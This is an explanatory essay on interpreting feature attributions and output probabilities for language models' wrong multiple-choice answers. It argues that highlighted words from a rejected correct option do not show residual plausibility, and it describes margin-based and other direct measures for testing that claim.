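# Do feature attributions show that a language model still finds a rejected answer plausible?

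## From highlighted words to a claim about what the model believes

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a given output. Researchers and engineers apply them to large language models to find out which words in a prompt led to an answer. When the answer is wrong, words that belong to the right answer sometimes get high scores. Some readers conclude from this that the model still found the right answer plausible and only just missed it.

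A constructed example shows the step. A model receives this question:

A steel spoon stands in a cup of hot tea. After a minute the handle feels hot. Why?

- A. Sunlight warms the handle.
- B. Steam from the tea heats the handle.
- C. Heat travels through the metal.
- D. The spoon makes its own heat.

The model answers B, which we call the chosen option. The correct option is C, because steel conducts heat from the tea up to the handle, and A and D are the remaining options. An attribution method then ranks the words of the prompt. The five highest are "spoon", "hot", "Steam", "travels" and "metal", and we call these the retained tokens, the part of the input that the explanation keeps. Of these, "travels" and "metal" occur only in C.

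Written out, the reasoning from those words to a claim about C runs like this:

1. The model answered B, and C was correct.
2. An explanation of that answer retains words that occur only in C.
3. The explanation retains a word only if the word contributed to what the model computed.
4. Words of C contribute to the computation only if C is a live candidate for the answer.
5. So the model still found C plausible when it answered B.

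Anyone can check lines 1 and 2. Line 3 is an assumption about the attribution method, and methods differ in how well they meet it. Line 4 is weak because a model can also use an option's words to reject that option. The conclusion depends on what "plausible" means, and its different meanings call for different evidence. A developer who accepts the conclusion will treat the decision as close and try to change it, for instance by rewording the prompt, but one who doubts it will suspect that the model never had a working grasp of conduction.

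### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation in plain terms. The model turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at the end computes one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

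pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Training typically uses T = 1. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare only the answer letters.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The useful quantity for a wrong answer is therefore the margin m, which is the logit of the chosen option minus the logit of the correct option. If the model chooses B, the correct answer is C, and no other options compete, then at T = 1 the probability of C is 1 / (1 + e^m). That probability is 27 percent at a margin of 1 and 0.25 percent at a margin of 6.

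### Where attribution scores come from

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe a software library for attribution and group its methods by what they need from the model. Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest is leave-one-out, also called ablation, which replaces one token with a neutral baseline and records how far the output falls. It can miss interactions between tokens. If either of two words is enough for the answer, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging a token's added effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added to the baseline. The number of model runs needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with input length, so in practice software samples some of the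 orders.

Gradient-based methods look inside the model. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector, and gradient times input multiplies that response by the vector itself. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

For a sufficiently smooth function f, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation also makes a backward pass through the network, but at certain steps it replaces the ordinary gradient with its own rules for distributing the output's value among the inputs.

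Other methods select a subset of the input instead of scoring each word. *Greedy rationalization*, the method of *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), starts from an empty set and keeps adding the word that most raises the probability of the token the model produced, until the subset alone yields that token. One decision can have several such subsets of different sizes, as *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) points out for the stricter case in which no smaller part of the subset would be enough.

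Most scores have a sign, which readers of coloured heat maps easily miss. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and explained a continuation that listed his interests. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golfing and −0.88 for hiking. In another test, they put four labelled film reviews into a prompt and explained the output "Positive" for a fifth. The example "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was labelled positive, had the largest score of the four in absolute size, but the score was negative (−0.28). A display that shaded the examples by absolute size alone would have made this one look like the main support for "Positive", although it made that output less likely.

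The scores also depend on what the analyst set out to explain. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that they have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies the model quantity being explained, the target output, what stays fixed, the generation process, and which tokens may receive credit. His main example is a misreading similar to the one about retained words. When he explained next-token predictions on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. These scores explain the next token, so they don't show that the prompt had little influence. In the spoon example, the scores explain why the model answered B, but the reader takes them as evidence about C. Contrastive attribution explains the margin between B and C, which is closer to the reader's question, and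 *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies it to real failures.

### Four things "the model still finds it plausible" can mean

The most modest meaning is that C had appreciable output probability when B won. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines 128 such errors by the model Qwen3.5-9B Instruct. In each, at least 0.2 of the probability for the first token lay on the correct concept, but a token of a competing concept was the most probable. In a comparison group of 840 correct answers that met the same threshold, the probability on the correct concept was more concentrated. Scattering matters because equivalent words such as "PC" and "computer" compete for the same slot, as Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. All of this evidence came from reading the probabilities, not from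 highlighted words.

Or the claim may be about behaviour, namely that the model would pick C on another try, or once B is gone. Trying again adds little for a one-token answer, because with plain random sampling the frequencies simply converge on the output probabilities, while other sampling settings can make the answers look far more uniform than the probabilities are. Taking B away is a different test. Suppose B has 97 percent, C has 2 percent, and A and D have half a percent each. If deleting B left the other logits alone, C would win with about two thirds of the probability. It was the runner-up, and it was also a very long way behind. (In a real model the deletion changes the prompt, so the other logits may move as well.)

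A more ambitious meaning is that somewhere in its activations the model ranks C as correct, whatever it outputs. Researchers look for such states with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from the activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe retesting probes that had separated true from false sentences with high accuracy. Once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original data. Even a probe that works would show only that the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street stress that this is not enough for a belief-like attitude, let alone a degree of confidence.

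Finally there is belief in a fuller sense. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

- accuracy, on questions where one would expect the model to be right;
- coherence, across negations, combinations and rewordings of a sentence;
- uniformity, so that the same reading method works from one subject to another;
- use, meaning that the state actually guides the output.

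Output probabilities do not directly show what a model believes either. Keeling and Street argue that these probabilities apply to tokens, while confidence applies to propositions. One can ask the model whether C is true and add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and their synonyms, but it is unclear how to count the probability assigned to "probably", and rewording the question changes the numbers.

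Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set the philosophical question aside. They gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments). They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted the answers of highly capable models well, with a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. It did much worse for weaker models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the confidence levels models report violate basic axioms of probability. Both results can hold, since Smolin and Wilder treat each response as a noisy measurement, which is also why they needed 16 per case. A heat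 map for one prompt is therefore much weaker evidence of what a model believes.

These meanings can diverge in practice. A model could encode C as true in its activations yet give it almost no probability, or it could give C a quarter of the probability because of a wording pattern unrelated to heat. Anyone who affirms or denies residual plausibility, meaning how plausible the model still finds a rejected option, therefore needs to state a test for it first.

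### Plausible to people

In the literature on explanations, "plausibility" usually means how convincing an explanation is to humans, while "faithfulness" means how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. These standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Sarti and colleagues accordingly measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation picks with the words human annotators picked. A high score on that measure is not evidence either way about whether the model considered C a possible answer. The word can also apply to answer options. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rate how plausible an option is, such as the wrong answer "movie" to a question about what someone enjoyed after the curtains drew back. These ratings are judgements given on request, and a model's rating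 of an option need not match the probability it gives that option when it has to answer.

The two senses are especially easy to confuse when the retained words come from the correct option. The reader knows that C is right, so "travels" and "metal" look like words a sensible reasoner would attend to, and the reader assumes that such a convincing explanation is also faithful. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) warn that agreement with human judgement supports only plausibility, because a model can reach the human answer by quite different means. They add that attribution methods describe mathematical properties of a model's decision function, and that interpreting these properties as "importance" needs justification. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the related point that one has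 to consider what people take highlighted words to mean as well as what the method computed. A set of scores can be perfectly faithful to the logit of B and still mislead readers who take them as evidence about C.

Faithfulness is, or should be, a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistic for any explanation to meet. Sarti and colleagues avoid the term because researchers use it in too many ways.

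### Rival reasons for a retained word

Suppose the explanation is reasonably faithful and "metal" did affect the output. The words in C may have made the model more likely to choose it, in which case the reader of the heat map is right, at least about output probability. But those words may instead have helped the model rule C out. A word that lowers the logit of C contributes to the choice of B, and a method that ranks words by the absolute size of their attributions will retain it. Models can also base a decision on what is missing. Zhou and colleagues describe images with a watermark at the top edge for one class and at the bottom edge for the other. A classifier can identify the second class by the empty top edge, and a correct attribution would then highlight that empty area.

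The word may also have supplied context. "Metal" in option C helps establish that the question is about materials and heat, which could raise the logits of several options together without favouring any of them. Features inside a model can behave similarly. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) audits internal features in multiple-choice answering and notes that a feature can be more active on questions the model gets wrong while hardly pointing towards either the correct answer or the strongest wrong one. Such a feature predicts errors without directly pushing the model towards either answer.

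The remaining possibility is that the highlighting is an artefact of the method and does not reflect how the model treated the option. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that *input reduction*, which removes words from a text for as long as the prediction holds, often leaves one or two words that make no sense to people, while the model's confidence stays about the same. Methods that assign scores can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with random labels and an inserted visual cue, so that any model with near-perfect accuracy had to rely almost entirely on the cue. Nearly all the attribution should therefore have gone to the altered region, but the best of five methods put only 69 percent there on average, and the region already covered 40 percent of the image. The figure comes from image classifiers, so it does not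 carry over to language models, but it does show how much credit a respectable method can give to parts of an input that a model barely used.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same word. "Metal" might set the topic, help C a little and receive some spurious attribution, and a single score would combine all three.

### Three constructed models

We can check the inference by arithmetic in small models whose workings we know. The three models constructed here each have three inputs: the question Q, the text of the chosen option B, and the text of the correct option C. Each input adds a fixed amount to each logit, and B and C are the only competing answers. The logit of B is the same in all three models, but the logit of C differs.

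| Constructed model | Logit | From Q | From text of B | From text of C | Total | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | B | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | |
| Model 1 | C | 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Model 2 | C | 3 | −7 | 2 | −2 | 0.0025 |
| Model 3 | C | 3 | 0 | −5 | −2 | 0.0025 |

Because the contributions add up, blanking out an input changes a logit by exactly the amount in the table. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give these same numbers when the baseline is blank inputs, so a misleading result can't be due to a poor choice among these methods.

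Published attributions can take the same form. *diagNNose* (2020) examines a model that picked the wrong verb form, and splits the logits of "approve" and "approves" into positive and negative contributions from parts of the sentence. The subject, "athletes", did not contribute enough to outweigh the negative contributions of other inputs. But real networks are not additive inside, and their attribution scores depend on the method. The constructed models therefore show that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

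In constructed model 1, the correct option, C, is a close competitor, one logit behind the top option. In constructed model 2, the text of C again adds 2 to C's logit, but the text of B subtracts 7, which leaves C with almost no probability. C has the same tiny probability in constructed model 3, but there it is because C's own text counts against it. If an analyst explains the logit of C and ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, the text of C comes first only in constructed model 3, where it is the main reason C is so improbable.

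## Measuring the rejected answer's standing without attribution

If residual plausibility means probability, the model's outputs already give it, so no attribution is needed. An attribution may help explain why C has a probability of 27 percent or 0.25 percent, but any reading of a heat map that conflicts with that probability is wrong. For example, it would be a mistake to call C a strong candidate in constructed model 2 because C's own text counts in its favour.

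There are five ways to measure C's standing directly. Some need logits, but others need only the text of the answers, so they can be used with the several commercial interfaces that restrict access to probabilities.

| Procedure | What it needs | Cost for one four-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | Log-probabilities of the next token | One pass, or four with rotated options |
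| Probability of the option's text | Log-probabilities of text the analyst supplies | Four passes, one per option |
| Share of repeated samples | Text only | One generated answer per sample |
| Rank among candidates | Log-probabilities of all candidates | One pass |
| Second-choice test | Text only | One further answer |

### The probability of the option letter

The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads the logits of the four letters and normalises over them:

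P(C) = e^(x_C) / (e^(x_A) + e^(x_B) + e^(x_C) + e^(x_D))

The result means little without the figures for A and D. In the earlier example with B at 97 percent, C's 2 percent put it ahead of A and D. If A, C and D each had 1 percent, the model would give C, the correct option, no more probability than the other options it didn't choose.

Some studies report only how spread out the probabilities are. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ Pₖ ln Pₖ, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, measured it for DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 ten-option questions, 4,726 of which the model got wrong. Entropy averaged 1.567 on the wrong answers and 0.845 on the right ones, out of a maximum of 2.303. The top option had an average probability of 0.249 when the model was wrong and 0.554 when it was right.

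So when this model erred, about three quarters of the probability lay outside the answer it chose, which is good evidence that many of its errors were made with low confidence. But this doesn't show whether the correct option held any of that probability. An even split between B and C has an entropy of 0.69, and so does an even split between B and A that leaves nothing for C.

Sun also told the model that its first attempt had shown uncertainty and asked it to solve the question again from scratch. Doing this for the 61 percent of questions with the least decisive probabilities raised accuracy from 60.72 to 84.03 percent. Sun suggests that many errors come from premature commitment rather than missing knowledge. That may be right, but the second attempt also gave the model more computation, so it may have derived answers that it had not found plausible on the first attempt.

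### How the letter reading goes wrong

Part of an option's probability may come from its letter or its place in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and compared accuracy across the four runs. When the models answered directly without examples, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Strong models can still have a large gap in some settings. With the same request, GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points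 in Chinese.

The usual remedy is to rotate the options so that each text occupies each place once, and to average:

P̄(C) = ¼ × [P₁(C) + P₂(C) + P₃(C) + P₄(C)]

Here C stands for the text about heat travelling through metal, whatever letter it has in a given rotation. (Rotation also serves as a control on attributions, which is a separate use.)

The order of the options can strongly affect a model's probabilities even when it barely affects its accuracy. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) studied three decision models, which return probabilities over a list of choices instead of writing text. He gave them lists of five identical copies of a correct choice, so every copy should have received 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged between 17 and 79 percentage points, depending on the model and the dataset. One model, Liquid d1, picked the first copy in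 97 or 98 percent of its answers. Yet when Munot moved a single correct tool from first to tenth position in a list, Liquid d1's accuracy changed by at most 4 points. Position seems to matter most when content doesn't separate the options. This could easily be true of rejected options, in which case the order of C, A and D below the winner would partly reflect their positions in the list.

The measurement also depends on a smaller choice, which is the token used for each answer letter. Many tokenisers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front, so an evaluator who ends the prompt with "Answer:" has to choose between them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices in 15 models. Reading the token that includes the space gave higher accuracy on MMLU in every model. Most gains were below three points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points on another benchmark.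 The choice of token also changed which model ranked first on MMLU.

The effect on calibration matters more here, because a claim about how plausible a rejected answer remains depends on the size of the probabilities as well as on which option is most probable. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. Changing the token reduced Gemma 3 4B's average calibration error from 7.40 to 1.74 points. *Mind the Gap* recommends reading the letter together with its space.

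The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that reading probabilities made sense for older systems, because some could only score the listed options and others followed instructions too poorly for their free text to be usable. Chat models often open with a phrase such as "The most likely answer is", and the probabilities at the first token may then favour a different letter from the one the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings heavily misrepresent the text that such models write, and that they depend more than the text does on prompt format and letter preferences.

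*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model's most probable letter matches the option chosen in its written response. Human annotators labelled the chosen option in 1,000 responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared these labels with the most probable letter using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. Agreement was 74.7 when the models could answer in any form and 94.1 when the prompt prescribed a format. Agreement between the annotators was 98.5.

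Anyone explaining an error should therefore first check that the model made it. If the letter probabilities favour B but the model writes that heat travels through the metal, the "rejected" option is the model's answer. Letter probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering, because its reasoning is then part of the input and the probability of C reflects how that reasoning came out. Similarly, Molfese and colleagues leave the letter reading out of their step-by-step condition because it can't handle text that comes before the answer.

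### Reading the wrong place in the output

Normalising over four letters always gives four numbers that add up to one, even when the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in *Scoring the Wrong Question* where this goes badly wrong. Their prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asks how many of a hundred readers would get it right if given only a short note about the passage. The model must choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, and the evaluator reads the probabilities of these numbers at the start of the reply.

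On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, so the model was answering the quoted question before it got to the forecast. The five forecasts together had a median probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but normalising these tiny probabilities produced an ordinary-looking distribution. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts ranked the readers' correct answers above their wrong ones 49 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token instead, the figure rose to 62 percent.

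To catch such cases, they add up the probability of the options' first tokens before normalising:

μ = Σ p(first token of each option)

When μ is below one half, most of the probability lies outside the options. In the spoon example, if μ were one in a million, "27 percent for C" would mean a probability of only 0.27 in a million. Guo and colleagues also recommend checking which token is most probable overall and reading the rest of the model's output. The options need different first tokens, because first-token probabilities can't distinguish options that begin with the same token.

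A low μ is a warning, but the scores may still be useful. The same researchers examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True" at a position where Qwen3 models nearly always write something else. On 500 trivia questions, this score ranked right answers above wrong ones 47 percent of the time. Comparing the probability of "True" with that of "False" at the same position raised the figure to 86 percent, although the two words together had almost no probability.

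### The probability of the option's text

An analyst can avoid letters altogether and ask how probable the words of each option are as an answer to the question. The model receives the question followed by one option, and the log-probabilities of the option's n tokens go into a sum or an average:

S = Σ log p(wᵢ | question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), and S̄ = S / n

The sum favours short options, because every further token lowers it. The average corrects for this, and choosing one or the other can change which option ranks first. In an invented example for the spoon question, option B has 8 tokens and a sum of −16, and option C has 6 tokens and a sum of −13.2. By the sum, C is about 16 times as probable as B. By the average, B is ahead with −2.0 against −2.2. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the average and scores each candidate without showing the model the other options. This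 keeps option letters and positions from affecting the scores, but it also changes the task, because the model no longer compares B with C.

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested how well such scores track plausibility. They gave three models of 7 billion parameters, each in two versions, pairs of sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The more plausible sentence had the higher summed log-probability in 91 to 93 percent of these pairs, and in 71 to 82 percent of harder pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Asking the models directly was less reliable, and two of the three did no better than chance with any of the prompts.

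Those pairs consist of nearly the same words, but answer options usually don't. Kauf and colleagues warn that log-probabilities also depend on word frequency, length and tokenisation. "Steam from the tea heats the handle" could score well just because the question has mentioned tea and a handle. A partial check is to score the same text after an unrelated question and see how much of its advantage remains.

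### The share of repeated samples

If an interface returns no probabilities, the analyst can ask the same question n times and count the c answers that choose the correct option. The estimated probability is c/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. Sampling adds little for a one-letter answer when the interface does return probabilities. It is the natural measure for a model that reasons before it answers, because the overall chance of choosing the correct option depends on many possible lines of reasoning, and a single letter probability reflects only one of them.

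With 100 samples, constructed model 1 would choose C about 27 times, give or take 4. Constructed models 2 and 3 would most likely never choose it. A hundred samples are therefore enough to distinguish a close competitor from a remote one, but not to distinguish a probability of 0.25 percent from zero.

Some reports count a question as known if the model gets it right at least once in k attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the standard formula for programming problems, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. For any p above zero, the result approaches 1 as k grows. Constructed models 2 and 3 would each have a 22 percent chance of giving C at least once in 100 attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 1,000 attempts. The measure can still be useful in programming, because a test can pick out a working program. On a four-option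 question it provides almost no information, since random guessing produces at least one right answer in ten attempts 94 percent of the time.

Consistency is much harder to achieve by luck. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has about a one in ten million chance of answering correctly ten times out of ten. A rejected option's count is again better compared with the counts of the other rejected options. If 100 samples give B 70 times and A, C and D ten times each, the model is unsure, but it doesn't favour C over A or D.

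### The rank of the correct answer

Questions without listed options need another measure. Several studies look at where the correct answer stands when one sorts the model's possible next tokens by probability. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, call their version Hits@k:

Hits@k = (questions whose correct answer is among the top k tokens) / (all questions)

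Tao and colleagues open with a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while giving the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. On general-knowledge questions from the database DBpedia, LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2 percent at k = 1 and 57.9 percent at k = 5. At k = 100, it scored 90.5 percent on the most popular subjects and 87.1 percent on obscure ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that models store far more knowledge than their answers show.

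How much the jump from 17 to 58 percent shows depends on how a model without the knowledge would score. The study's matching rule is loose, since a token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. "Olympia" contains five such strings, and both "Olympic" and "Ethiopia" would match at least one of them. A list of 100 tokens gives many chances for accidental matches, and longer answers give more.

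The rule may also affect comparisons between models. At k = 100, the LLaMA2 models scored about 71 percent, about 20 points below LLaMA3. Tao and colleagues suggest newer training data as the reason, but vocabulary size could account for part of the difference. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and LLaMA3's has about 128,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long tokens, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer.

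They defend the measure on the grounds that the gap between Hits@k and accuracy appears across subject areas, and that Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy. Both observations could also hold if the measure partly counts accidental matches. Their attempt to recover the answers is more informative. The prompt had allowed the models to reply "unsure", and more than half of LLaMA3-8B's replies on DBpedia were "unsure", an empty string or a repetition. When the researchers blocked the tokens for "unsure", the share of correct answers on popular subjects rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for LLaMA3-8B and from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for LLaMA3-70B. So the models did suppress some correct answers, but far fewer than one would expect from a Hits@100 of 90 percent.

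A fair chance level compares the correct answer only with candidates of the same kind. If a question asks for one of 24 countries and the model's top country is wrong, the correct one will be among the next four by chance in 4 of 23 cases, or 17 percent. This chance level is still too lenient if the model ranks France high for every question. A safer one is how often the correct answers to other questions of the same kind appear near the top of each ranking. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) shuffles answers across questions in this way to set the chance level for a measurement on internal states, and the method would work equally well for output rankings.

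Rana also checked the ranking with an independent test. He asked four open models 2,256 factual questions whose answers came from fixed sets of countries, cities, languages and sports. He called a wrong answer a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings of a multiple-choice version of the question, and a gap otherwise. Near misses made up between 52 and 60 percent of the errors of the three larger models, and 6 percent of those of Llama-3.2-1B. A model that guessed independently each time would pass this test in about 5 percent of cases, so the small model's near misses could be luck.

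The rank of the right answer among candidates of its kind separated near misses from gaps fairly well, placing a random near miss ahead of a random gap 77 to 82 percent of the time. Ranking by the model's confidence in its wrong answer did so only 49 to 66 percent of the time, so a hesitant error is not necessarily a near miss. Rank among comparable candidates is therefore a useful but imperfect indicator of what a model can recognise, at least for short factual questions and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

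### The second-choice test

The remaining procedure asks what the model would choose if its preferred answer were unavailable. The analyst deletes the chosen option, presents the other three and asks again. Over a set of errors, the result is

second-choice rate = (errors after which the model picks the correct option) / (all errors)

and a model that picks at random among the K − 1 options left will score 1/(K − 1). The test needs only text, and one further answer per error.

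The earlier estimate that C would rise from 2 percent to two thirds, which is P(C) / (1 − P(B)), assumed that deleting B leaves the ratios between the other options unchanged, an assumption economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests it with lists of 2 to 35 options and finds that it fails in both models examined, because adding options raised the correct option's probability relative to a given rival's. The assumption may still work for averages. Munot took lists with several correct choices, removed the most probable one, sent the lists again, and compared the next correct choice's new probability with the formula's prediction. The averages differed by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and the dataset. This is only an approximate guide to the errors at issue here, because he removed a correct choice and not a wrong one. An average can also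 hide large differences in single cases.

A different test is to ask again without deleting any options. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) does this by challenging models' answers to physics questions and recording their second responses. On the five-option questions, most of the weaker models rose only to the chance level of one fifth. A model can keep its first answer or give in to the challenge, so the result mixes its ranking of the options with its response to being contradicted.

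Suppose a model makes 200 errors on four-option questions. When the option it chose is deleted, it picks the correct one in 120 cases, or 60 percent. Picking at random would be correct one third of the time, or in about 67 cases, with a standard error of 6.7, so 120 is about eight standard errors above chance. Across these errors, the model clearly favors the correct option over the other two that remain.

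One third may be too low a baseline, however. Test writers often include options that are easy to dismiss, such as "The spoon makes its own heat", so a model can pick C by elimination without understanding conduction. Molfese and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions. The analyst can run the same three-option lists without the question. If the model still picked the correct option in 90 of the 200 cases (again an invented number), the excess over the baseline would shrink from 27 percentage points to 15.

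The rate also doesn't show which of the 200 errors were close. Suppose the model reliably ranks C second in 80 cases and picks at random among the three remaining options in the other 120. It will then choose C about 80 + 40 = 120 times, and about a third of those choices will be luck. The total would also be about 120 if the model had a 60 percent chance of choosing C in every case. Repeating the test on one question, with the three options in all six orders and the question in several wordings, would show whether the choice of C is stable for that question.

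Even a stable second choice may have been far behind the first, as C is in constructed models 2 and 3. The model also has to choose something. When Munot gave Jev and Liquid d1 lists with no correct choice, both still answered every time, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87. A confident choice of C after B is deleted is therefore weak evidence that C was a serious candidate beforehand. For the spoon question, the analyst has to read the margin with all four original options present to find out whether it was.

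## Choosing which output the attribution explains

The margin shows how far C was behind B, but not which words of the prompt put C in that position. Attribution can help identify those words if it has the right target, which is the single number it explains. A wrong answer has at least four possible targets. In the table, x is a logit and p is a probability.

| Target | Formula | Question it answers |
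|---|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen option | x_B | Which words raised or lowered B's own score? |
| Probability of the chosen option, or its logarithm | p_B = e^(x_B) / Σₖ e^(xₖ) | Which words made B more or less likely, compared with everything else the model could have written? |
| Logit of the correct option | x_C | Which words raised or lowered C's own score? |
| Margin | m = x_B − x_C | Which words favoured B over C, and which favoured C over B? |

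Attribution software often selects the output by default. Miglani and colleagues describe a library that explains the text the model was most likely to write, unless the analyst supplies another text or another function of the logits.

### The targets in the constructed models

When the target is the logit of B, the attribution in all three constructed models is 1 for the question, 4 for the text of B and −1 for the text of C. But the probability of C is 27 percent in constructed model 1 and 0.25 percent in the other two. We can't tell from these scores how plausible C is, because they are computed without C's logit.

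Explaining the logit of C has the opposite fault. In constructed model 1, that logit is 3. If the text of B added 9 to B's logit instead of 4, the attribution of C's logit would not change, but C's probability would fall from 27 percent to 0.25 percent.

The margin depends on both logits, and its attribution is the difference between theirs:

| Constructed model | From Q | From text of B | From text of C | Total (margin) | Probability of C |
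|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −2 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Model 2 | −2 | 11 | −3 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Model 3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0025 |

Only the total of the scores determines C's probability. In both constructed models 1 and 2, the text of C scores −3, which means that it cut B's lead by three logits. But C is about a hundred times as probable in model 1, because the text of B scores 6 there and 11 in model 2.

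So the total shows how plausible the rejected answer remains, and anyone with access to the logits can get it by subtraction. Attribution also shows which parts of the input produced B's lead. Constructed models 2 and 3 have the same margin, but the text of C reduces B's lead in constructed model 2, while it supplies four of the six logits in that lead in constructed model 3. To fix constructed model 2, a developer should look at what makes "Steam from the tea heats the handle" so attractive. For constructed model 3, the developer should find out why C's correct statement about conduction favors B.

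In a real model the scores may not add up to the margin. If a method has the completeness property, its scores add up to the difference between the margin on the actual input and the margin on a baseline. So if the letter B already leads by 2 logits when the prompt is blank, the attributions of a margin of 6 will add up to 4. The numerical calculation can also be inaccurate. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 50 steps along the path from the baseline, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in the explained logit by a median of 121 percent of that change. With 200 steps the median was still 47 percent. Most of the error came from the model switching sub-networks along the path. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the discrepancy at 200 steps fell to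 17 percent.

The scores still ranked words usefully. For 91 percent of the outputs tested, deleting words in order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order. An attribution can therefore identify influential words even when its total estimates the margin poorly.

### Signs and rankings

Many readers see only the tokens an explanation retains, not their signed scores. If an explanation of the margin keeps the two inputs with the largest absolute scores, it will keep the text of B and the text of C in all three constructed models. The reader will see the same two texts each time, although the text of C favours C in models 1 and 2 and favours B in model 3.

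Dropping the negative scores doesn't help this reader. Positive scores for the margin favour B, so the text of C would be retained only in constructed model 3. That would be a sign that the model had treated that text as evidence against C, which is the opposite of what the reader concludes.

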